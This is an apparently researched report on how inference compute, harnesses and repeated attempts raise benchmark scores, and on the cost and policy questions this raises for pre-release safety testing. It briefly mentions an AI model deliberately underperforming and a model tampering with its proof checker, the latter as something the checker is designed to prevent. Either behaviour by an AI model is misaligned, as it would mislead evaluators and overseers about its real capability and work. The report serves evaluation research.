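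ARC Prize also wants to avoid giving a model credit for the ingenuity of the people who built its harness. As an extreme example, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In an earlier test, it hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Apparently, a harness can contain a strategy that works only on some games.

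The Provider Adapter is harder to dismiss on these grounds because its features have nothing to do with the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to all users of a developer's service but rejects harnesses designed for the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different developers may make the comparison less equal, but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

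A shared interface can also favor some models over others. Discarding private reasoning hurts a model most if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Anthropic's models.

Scores on the Standard harness aren't fully comparable over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new system prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Some of the improvement since March may therefore come from the prompt.

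Some of the gain may also come from training on similar games. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, scored 30.2% in July, compared with about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles. This suggests, but does not prove, that part of the gain was specific to the format. Using the same harness for every model does not remove that advantage.

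The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what users could do with a model because, as TNW notes, any developer can use the same documented features. If the games tested a dangerous skill, a tester who had only the 17.5% score at low effort would have greatly underestimated the model, which reached 98.0% at the same effort with a better memory.

Other harnesses can add still more. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model run its own code. For a maze game, Astra wrote programs to find paths, handle combat and predict how patrols would move. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, partly because its human testers couldn't run code and didn't even have a notepad.

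Opus 5 also gained from other harnesses. TNW reports that the model cleared every level with one that Nvidia built, and Strands Agents claims a score of 99.95% with its own. Outsiders normally have only the public games to test on, so comparing these results directly with Opus 5's official 30.2% would be a mistake. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent on whether the public games are easier or harder than the semi-private ones.

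A model may also underperform deliberately, which no increase in budget corrects.

### Four versions of one agent

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, changed parts of a harness one step at a time. All four versions used OpenAI's Codex with access to files, a command line and the programming language Python. They differed in what the agent had to do with its theory of each game:

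- Text: keep a written description of the rules.
- Program: also write and maintain a program that simulates the game.
- Simplification: also respond to repeated prompts to simplify that program.
- Verification: also use supplied templates and tools to check that the program exactly reproduces the moves recorded so far.

Rodionov ran each version with two models at two levels of reasoning effort, once on each of the 25 public games.

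| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The newer model added about 24 points on average across the four versions, and higher effort added about 14. The full verification version scored 2.3 to 13.1 points higher than the text version but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens. Requiring a simulation program didn't reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score at both effort levels.

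The simplification step is the study's closest test of prompting, because that version differs from the previous one only in its extra prompts. These prompts changed the score by between −2.9 and +8.4 points, but they also raised weighted token use by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the extra tokens, Rodionov would have needed another version with the same extra tokens but no simplification prompts.

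Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In one game, the verification version scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, but 100% with the weaker GPT-5.4 at the same effort. A difference that large in one game changes the 25-game average by almost four points.

Rodionov then tested GPT-5.6 Sol with an updated harness. Together with OpenAI's results, this gives four scores for the same model on the same public games.

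| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's text version, maximum effort | 96.0% |
| Rodionov's verification version, maximum effort | 98.8% |

The largest jump in score is between OpenAI's harness and an agent that could keep files and run code. Adding the elaborate checking procedure raised that agent's score by only 2.8 points and used more than three times as many tokens. The studies had different rules, however. Rodionov allowed up to 1,500 actions per level and prompted the agent to analyse its failures. GPT-5.6 Sol was also released after the public games, so they may have been in its training data. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but the model could still have recognised a game from its appearance.

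Rodionov paid $1,800 for nine ChatGPT subscriptions, which covered all 525 runs in the results, or about $3.43 per run. The same runs would have cost far more at OpenAI's per-token API prices, so the dollar cost of a run is only a rough measure of the computation it used.

### The falling price of o3's score

ARC-AGI-1, an earlier ARC test, had already shown the effect of a large inference budget. In that test, a system must infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids, with no interaction. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 75% in a low-compute mode and 88% in a high-compute mode. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, puts the cost at $200 per task in the first mode and over $1,000 in the second, so the gain of about 13 points cost at least five times as much per task.

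The exact costs are uncertain. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives $27 per task for the low-compute mode, less than a seventh of the later estimate. The two estimates may assume different token prices. Both are well above the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize paid people.

By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 75% for $0.49 per task, 55 to 400 times less than o3 had cost. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 97.5%. An expensive result was thus a good guide to what would be cheap within a year, but more efficient reasoning may not fully explain the drop in cost. ARC Prize believes that newer models have trained on a lot of ARC-like data. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's correct colour for each number without being given the colour code.

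### Inference, systems and asset gains

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements of this kind non-model gains, because they don't require a better base model. They distinguish three types:

- Inference gain comes from more computation at the time of use. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
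- Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, harnesses or narrow additional training. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.
- Asset gain comes from something that the developer and testers don't have. A government might connect a model to classified data on undisclosed software flaws, for instance.

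o3's improvement between its two modes was an inference gain. Astra's improvement with the Provider Adapter was mainly a systems gain, since the cost fell. Rodionov's verification version combined the two. Goemans and colleagues expect such combinations to be common, and argue that they make tests before release less reliable as a guide to later risks.

Davidson and colleagues (2023) introduced a common scale for these gains by expressing each as an equivalent increase in training compute. Suppose an enhancement raises the score of a model trained with compute C. If a model would need training compute C* to reach the same score without the enhancement, then

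compute-equivalent gain = C* / C.

When scores rise by g points for every tenfold increase in training compute, an enhancement that adds d points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(d/g). If g is 10, for example, a harness that adds 15 points has a gain of 10^1.5, so it raises the score as much as using about 32 times the training compute. Goemans and colleagues cite a much larger gain from Davidson's study, in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

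The result is very sensitive to g. If each tenfold increase in training compute added only 5 points, the same 15-point gain from the harness would equal a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. Estimating g for Astra would require scores from a series of models that differ only in training compute. The calculation also assumes that enough training would produce the higher score. ARC Prize doubted this for o3, arguing that training a larger version of GPT-4 on more data would not have matched o3's results on ARC-AGI-1. If that is right, C* doesn't exist and the gain can't be expressed in training compute.

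## Epoch AI's open problems and program rebuilding

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has built two benchmarks on which a single attempt can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. In one, models try to solve open mathematics problems. In the other, which Epoch developed with METR, they rebuild existing programs from scratch. Testers can repeat an attempt that costs a few dollars until they know how often a model succeeds, but on these benchmarks they have to choose between longer attempts and more attempts.

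### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 problems from Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He picked problems hard and interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Each model made one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

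AI systems had already solved several well-known open problems in 2026, but nobody could calculate a success rate from the announcements. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that people who announce successes rarely say how many problems they tried or how much they spent. Testing systems on a fixed list of problems with a fixed budget provides both numbers.

### Checking a proof without an answer key

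Open problems have no answer key, unlike the mathematics problems in AISI's seven-benchmark study. For this reason, some earlier benchmarks included only problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with a certain property. This excludes most open problems, which ask for a proof of a general statement. Some of the problems that remain may also be impossible, because the object doesn't exist. Epoch estimates that this is the case for 10% to 40% of the problems in its earlier collection of this kind.

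FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean, a programming language in which a small core program can check every logical step of a proof. Epoch fixes the Lean statement of each conjecture in advance, and the model must prove that statement or its negation. A separate program, Comparator, then checks the submission on a clean copy of the software that the model can't reach. It accepts a proof only if the statement and all the definitions behind it match Epoch's copy, the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and the core program confirms every step again, so a model can't pass by proving an easier statement or tampering with its own copy of Lean.

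The main remaining risk is that a problem was mistranslated into Lean. Volunteers on a Google DeepMind project had already translated 50 of the conjectures. Epoch had an AI system translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed those translations.

Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. In May, an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture. The written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the Lean library lacked. The $300 budget has to cover both the mathematics and the translation, so Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

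### The $300 score and the $220,000 total

Astra's score of two out of 68 measures how often it solves a problem from this list on its first attempt at a set price. At that rate, each solution costs about $10,000, most of it spent on failed attempts. Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none, which alone would be weak evidence that Astra is better. But when Epoch reran Astra on those two problems, it solved them every time.

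Those repeats were part of a larger set of extra attempts, many with bigger budgets or a different agent set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
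| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The first n powers of two have this property, and the largest of them is 2^(n − 1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra disproved this.

Astra's total of five solved problems shows that it can solve these problems, but is weak evidence of how often it would solve others like them. Astra attempted 56 of the 63 unsolved problems between two and five times each, and apparently attempted the other seven only once. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the extra attempts as ad hoc and give no rule for dividing them among the problems. Across all the problems, Astra succeeded in 14 of about 199 attempts, or 7%, but ten of the 14 successes came from problems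 74 and 126. If every problem counts equally, the average success rate is 4.7%.

The choice of problems also affects the count of five. If the testers favoured problems that Astra had seemed close to solving, they probably found more solutions than they would have by splitting the same money evenly. But Astra may have been able to solve some of the problems left unsolved. A model that solves a problem on a third of its attempts has a 30% chance of failing three times in a row.

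A pricing problem makes the difference between the two figures harder to interpret. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. The attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also solved problem 1 during this run, for $405, but Epoch later removed that success from the score. One attempt per problem was therefore enough to solve three of the five with nearly twice the intended budget. The other two, problems 548 and 571, needed extra attempts. The successful attempt at 548 cost less than the failed benchmark attempt, so a fresh start or a different set-up apparently mattered more for that problem than a larger budget.

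The correction can't undo every effect of the error. Astra could check how much of its budget remained, and when it had spent $300, the tool showed about $160. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the model might have worked differently if the tool had shown the true figure.

Extra spending brought sharply diminishing returns. Epoch puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which fits a $300 cap, but the true cost of the failed attempts implies about $37,000. If so, at least $183,000 went to the extra attempts, which solved two more problems at over $90,000 each. Some of that money went to solving the first three problems again, so searching only for new solutions might have cost less.

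Other people soon solved more of the list. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from the over 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Epoch keeps these outside solutions separate from its scores because they don't show what a model can do for $300. Later models may also train on the published proofs. Epoch can drop solved problems from future comparisons, but the 51 that remain are probably harder on average than the original 68.

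### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, released in June 2026, tests whether a model can write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. The model gets documentation and example tests and can run the original program, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. The 25 programs range from small utilities to large tools for cryptography and biology.

A solution counts only if its output matches the original program's on every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the model, so it can't pass by memorising the examples. The harness uses context compaction. The model can also check its work against the visible tests without limit, and this kind of feedback makes extra compute most useful.

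In the original study, attempts had no time limit and could each use up to 1 billion tokens, with a different token limit for the largest programs. One attempt on a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. By comparison, many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, according to Epoch.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Epoch estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The share of programs solved at least once across all models and attempts is higher, as it was for the Erdős problems. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the study's finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and another four had a run that passed more than 99% of the tests.

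The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large programs, which were the hardest, but according to the passage Clark quotes, models successfully rebuilt some of them, including Apple's configuration language pkl. The two accounts probably apply different standards. The best versions of the biology toolkit gotree, Epoch's best-known example, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch calls them near-perfect, but they fail a standard that requires passing every test.

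Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. At the $120 an hour that Ord used for a human engineer, that work would cost roughly $10,000 to $80,000. The model's run cost at most about 3% as much, so even MirrorCode's unusually large budgets are small compared with the estimated cost of an engineer's work.

It isn't clear whether scores were still rising at the cap, because Epoch's project page and leaderboard notes give no scores at smaller budgets. AISI says that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. This shows that some models can use a very large budget, but not that an even larger one would help. The Decoder reports that failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Some may have needed only more time, but a model can also get stuck on the last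 few features.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows ten times as many tokens, but it can't settle the question either. Epoch AI warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with the study's, because the leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses fewer programming languages. It also limits each attempt to seven days, little more than a third of the length of the 19-day run. An agent would have to process about 16,500 tokens per second to use 10 billion in a week, so many attempts may run out of time before they reach the token limit.

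The models may have seen the original programs in training, since all the programs are open source. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on others that did. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch can't rule out some effect. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of these programs are collections of standard functions that a model can write one at a time. An engineer starting a new product also has no finished version to compare it with. The results are better evidence about long, well-specified projects than about software development in general.

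### What large evaluations cost

Until recently, a large budget for agent tests paid for many short attempts. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web use, science and customer service. Their 21,730 attempts used about 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000. A single MirrorCode attempt may now use four times as many tokens as that entire study.

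| Evaluation | Attempts | Total cost | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 | About $40,000 | $1.84 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Astra's 99.9% run | 55 games | $18,817 | $342 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all Astra attempts | About 199 | Over $220,000 | About $1,100 |

The choice of model affects the cost as much as the length of the attempts does. In September 2025, tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 cost at least 150 times as much as tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More expensive models weren't always much better. On one science benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the price.

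Mistakes also become more expensive. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one agent's results because its harness leaked data. They discovered the leak only after paying for the runs. A standard harness can also lower a model's score. Princeton's SAgE team reports on the website of its *HAL* leaderboard that Opus 4.5 did far better on one benchmark when the team replaced the original harness with one that uses Claude Code. After correcting some grading errors, the team declared that benchmark solved.

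MirrorCode's leaderboard requires 90 attempts per model, three at each of 30 tasks. Testing one model would cost about $23,000 if every attempt cost as much as the gotree run, or $234,000 if every attempt cost as much as the 19-day run.

### Stopping repeats early

One way to save money is to stop repeating a test once the result is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that does this while an evaluation is running. After each batch of results, it calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the model's true success rate with a chosen probability (97% by default). It stops when

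upper end of the interval − lower end < δ,

where δ is the precision the tester wants. If δ is 0.05, the estimate is good to within about 2.5 percentage points. The tool applies this rule both to repeats of a single task and to whole groups of tasks. It can also stop when the interval has almost ceased to shrink.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 short tasks and ten planned repeats. Pilditch ran every test to the end and compared the full score with the score at the point where optstop would have stopped. Optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. The scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

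Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because the next attempt might be the first to succeed. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with δ, so it needs much more data before stopping. The nine main tests never triggered this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately.

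Optstop can save much less on long agent tasks, because it can skip attempts but not shorten them. FrontierMath Erdős has only one attempt per problem, so there are no repeat attempts to skip. Optstop also couldn't stop that benchmark early because the estimate was already precise enough. By a rough calculation that treats the attempts as independent, estimating a 3% success rate to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 220 attempts, more than three times as many as the benchmark has. Optstop could save more on MirrorCode, up to a third of the cost, by skipping the third attempt whenever the first two agree.

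That saving can mean missing a solution. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. If its true success rate on such a problem is one in three, skipping the third attempt lowers the chance of seeing a solution from 70% to 56%.

A precise score can still be an inaccurate measure of what a model could do with more compute. If a token cap cuts off most attempts, more repeats will only give a more precise estimate of the success rate under that cap. The money optstop saves on easy tasks can pay for longer attempts at hard ones, but evaluators still have to run those attempts. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which could also help when a test would cost too much to run at all.

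## Gemini 3 Deep Think and the budget for safety tests

Developers usually publish safety results when they release a new model. They can also make an existing model more capable by letting it use more computation, but it is less clear whether that calls for new tests. The question came up in February 2026, when Google upgraded Deep Think, a setting in which its Gemini models use more computation to answer. Three months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had described Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro, then the company's most advanced model.

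### A release without safety results

Google released the upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think on 12 February (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*). Scores rose sharply on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Upgraded Deep Think |
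|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.5% | 48.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, Elo score) | 2,512 | 3,455 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.0% | 81.5% |

Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, lists benchmark scores and customers' projects but doesn't mention safety tests. Google AI Ultra subscribers could use the new version the same day.

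Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked publicly whether he had missed the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and risks. He thought it would be "nuts" not to produce one after such a jump. He also worried that a company that discloses risks gets scrutiny while one that publishes nothing avoids it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, quotes Calvin and gives Google's answer second-hand. Google first made a statement that it had to correct. It then said that its safety framework didn't strictly require an assessment of the upgrade, but that it had done additional testing and would share the results soon.

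Google had given an earlier version its own model card in August 2025, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025). The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that "exceptional differences" from earlier models had triggered a full safety review. Critics also remembered that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview without a system card. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) recounts complaints that this broke several public commitments.

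Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was in force in February. It called for a risk assessment at the first external deployment of a new frontier model and dealt with later versions of the same model separately. How the framework applied to the upgraded Deep Think therefore depended on whether it was a new model, a new version, or the old model with a larger budget.

The following week, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announced a new model and called it the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. Mowshowitz concludes that the upgraded Deep Think was Gemini 3.1 Pro in a particular configuration. If so, subscribers had been using Gemini 3.1 Pro for a week before Google announced it or published anything about its risks.

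### What Google found

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full safety evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", so the charge that Google had done no risk assessment was wrong. The complaint about timing is still valid. The card dates the results only to February 2026, so it doesn't show whether Google finished the tests before subscribers got access.

Google tests for what it calls critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets an alert threshold below each level, meant to give warning early enough that no model reaches the critical level before the next round of tests. Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert thresholds for weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. The model crossed the alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but did not reach the critical level.

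Google tested the model's hacking ability with and without Deep Think, and found that the mode made it "considerably worse" after accounting for inference costs. Even at high levels of inference, Deep Think showed no sign of greater hacking ability.

The first of these findings could hold even if Deep Think raised the success rate. Suppose the ordinary mode succeeds on 5% of attempts at $2 each, and Deep Think on 10% of attempts at $20 each. The expected cost per success is $40 in the ordinary mode and $200 with Deep Think. The second finding is stronger. It seems to conflict with the gains AISI found from larger budgets on hacking tasks, but the two may be compatible, because AISI let agents take more steps and see the results, while a mode like Deep Think may spend most of the extra computation on reasoning between steps. Google gives no budgets, success rates or costs, so nobody outside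 the company can check this explanation.

In the other four areas, the card reports results only for Deep Think mode. That is a sensible way to save money if the model is always at least as capable with more computation. The hacking results are a reason to doubt this, especially for tasks an agent carries out in many steps.

Testing a single mode also makes it hard to tell what the extra computation added. On METR's RE-Bench research problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. The model and the mode may both have contributed, but readers can't separate their effects without a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its ordinary mode.

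### Noam Brown's reply to the critics

Before Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that the critics were focusing on the wrong problem. He said that anyone willing to build a harness and pay for more inference could already get capabilities well beyond Deep Think's from existing models. If so, withholding Deep Think would protect nobody, and the real failure was that developers had assessed the existing models at small budgets. He added that most safety frameworks date from about 2023, before extra inference was an effective way to raise performance. He proposed asking what a model could do with, for example, $1,000 of inference and a very good harness.

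Brown gave a talk on the subject, *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, at a workshop on 26 April and published an article in June. In the talk's abstract, he recommends that developers report curves of performance against compute instead of single scores, and update benchmarks and safety frameworks to reflect "realistic high-compute use".

His defence of the release depends on the details of Deep Think, though his general argument doesn't. He assumed that the underlying model had already been through a safety assessment, and outsiders couldn't have built a system from Gemini 3.1 Pro before Google released it.

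The ARC-AGI-2 scores give a rough idea of how much the new model mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% in its ordinary mode, 46 points above Gemini 3 Pro. The upgraded Deep Think scored 53.5 points above Gemini 3 Pro, so most of that gain was possible without Deep Think.

Extra inference had improved the older model much less. According to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the November preview of Deep Think spent 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score from 31.1% to 45.1%. That is 7 points per tenfold increase in spending. At the same rate, Gemini 3 Pro would have needed about 44 million times its ordinary budget to reach 84.6%.

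A better harness might have used the money more efficiently, and outsiders weren't limited to Google's models. Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, scored 68.8%. Brown's claim is more plausible for a system built on Opus 4.6 than for one built on Gemini 3 Pro, but someone still needs to show that outsiders could have matched Deep Think.

Mowshowitz, who at the time also thought that only the harness had changed, answered Brown that Google had to run tests whether or not its harness was better than what outsiders could build. If it was no better, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar one months earlier, before releasing the model, and its competitors should have done the same. If it was appreciably better, the harness needed tests of its own.

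He also argues that much of the difficulty of using more inference is working out how to do it. A product that lets anyone turn $1,000 into $1,000 worth of useful computation removes that difficulty. Brown partly concedes this, acknowledging that Deep Think would make good harnesses more available to casual users. That is a large exception for a safety test, because many thresholds are defined by what people with little expertise can do.

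Some capability gains require more expertise than others. In AISI's simulated network attacks, the person running the model needed no particular skill to benefit from a larger token limit, but on ARC-AGI-3, most of the gain came from the design of the harness. The critics' case is strongest when a developer's product includes a harness that ordinary users couldn't easily build.

### Testing at $10 million per attempt

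Brown's recommendation runs into an obvious problem of cost. In his June article he considers a budget of $10 million per attempt. A benchmark with 100 tasks and five attempts at each would then cost

100 × 5 × $10 million = $5 billion.

No developer will pay that for one evaluation, so Brown proposes testing at smaller budgets and projecting the results upwards. The same benchmark costs $50,000 at $100 per attempt and $500,000 at $1,000. A projection from $1,000 to $10 million per attempt covers a 10,000-fold increase in budget.

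AISI's hypothetical example, in which a model succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, shows how much such a projection depends on the choice of curve. The budget rises 25-fold between the two points. A straight line on a logarithmic budget axis gains 17.9 points for every tenfold increase:

success rate (%) = 30 + 17.9 × log10(t / 50 million),

where t is the number of tokens. This line has no upper limit. A logistic curve keeps the success rate p between 0 and 1. Fitted to the same two points, it is

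ln(p / (1 − p)) = −0.85 + 1.5 × log10(t / 50 million).

The logistic curve implies that the model will solve every task with a large enough budget. If there are tasks the model cannot solve at any budget, the curve needs a lower ceiling. The last column of the table uses a ceiling of 40%, chosen for illustration.

| Tokens per attempt | Straight line | Logistic curve | Logistic curve with a 40% ceiling |
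|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 million | 17% | 13% | 16% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 500 million | 48% | 66% | 39% |
| 5 billion | 66% | 90% | 40% |
| 50 trillion | 137% | Over 99.9% | 40% |

At ten times the largest budget tested, the forecasts already differ by 27 points. The bottom row is roughly the number of tokens that $10 million would buy at AISI's average of $10 for an attempt capped at 50 million tokens. The money would probably buy fewer, because some of those attempts ended early. At the $85 that AISI paid for 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6, it would buy about 12 trillion. The straight-line forecast is useless at either figure because it passes 100% at about 410 billion tokens, which would cost $82,000 at the $10 rate.

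Even with more measurements between 2 million and 50 million tokens, a tester could easily be unable to tell which of the three curves is right, although they lead to opposite conclusions far beyond the tested range. At 10 million tokens, the curves differ by at most about 4 percentage points. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the standard error of a success rate near 15% is about 2 points if all attempts are independent, and about 4 if attempts at the same task always agree.

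A single agent also could not spend $10 million in a reasonable time. At 10 billion tokens a week, the pace that MirrorCode's leaderboard limits imply, it would need about 96 years to process 50 trillion. Someone would have to run many agents at once, and the projection would then have to predict how often at least one of them succeeds or how well they divide up work. Tests of a single agent provide little evidence about how well agents divide up work.

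When attempts are independent, the forecast depends on tasks that the model almost never solves. Five test attempts are rarely enough to distinguish these from tasks that it can't solve at all.

### How well projections have worked

Few checks of such forecasts have been published, and the most encouraging one concerns repeated attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues, who explained why failures over many problems fall as a power law, also tried to forecast that law's exponent from fewer attempts. They estimated how success rates vary across problems and calculated the exponent from that distribution, which reduced the relative error by about a factor of ten compared with fitting a line to the overall curve. But their method counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it doesn't predict how one agent will perform in a longer attempt.

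Methods that choose one answer from many samples can stop improving abruptly. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) cite Minerva, a Google model for mathematics. Taking its most common answer raised its score on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains ended before 100 samples. Extending that rise in a straight line, with the number of samples on a logarithmic scale, would have given a prediction of at least 67% for 10,000 samples.

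Projections can be similarly misleading for agents. In METR's test of Claude Opus 4.5, performance was still rising at 8 million tokens, but extending that curve would have overestimated the gain from only quadrupling the budget. Google's hacking tests with Deep Think suggest the same problem, but without numbers.

Projections can also be too low. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so the completion rates at smaller budgets were all zero and showed no upward trend to extrapolate.

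These cases support making short projections and checking them. A developer could fit a curve to runs costing up to $100, write down a forecast for $1,000, and pay for that test on all or some of the tasks. A correct forecast would give some support for projecting the next step up, but little for projecting to $10 million, which is 100,000 times the largest budget used to fit the curve. A wrong forecast would leave no reason to trust the curve at that budget. A few very expensive attempts at the most worrying tasks would be more informative than a long projection.

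### What policies and rules require

None of the main rules specifies how many tokens or dollars to spend on safety tests. Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, two months after the dispute, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still listed it as the newest version in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that in evaluations "we seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". The aim is to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model" under the specific threats Google has identified. Google thus accepts Brown's principle that a test should cover what others may build, but decides for itself what is appropriate and likely.

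Version 3.1 also says that a later version of a model needs a new assessment when it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. An upgrade like Deep Think, with 53.5 more points on ARC-AGI-2, would seem to meet the first condition. The second depends on Google's judgement, so Google could still publish no new assessment for such an upgrade, much as it reportedly argued in February.

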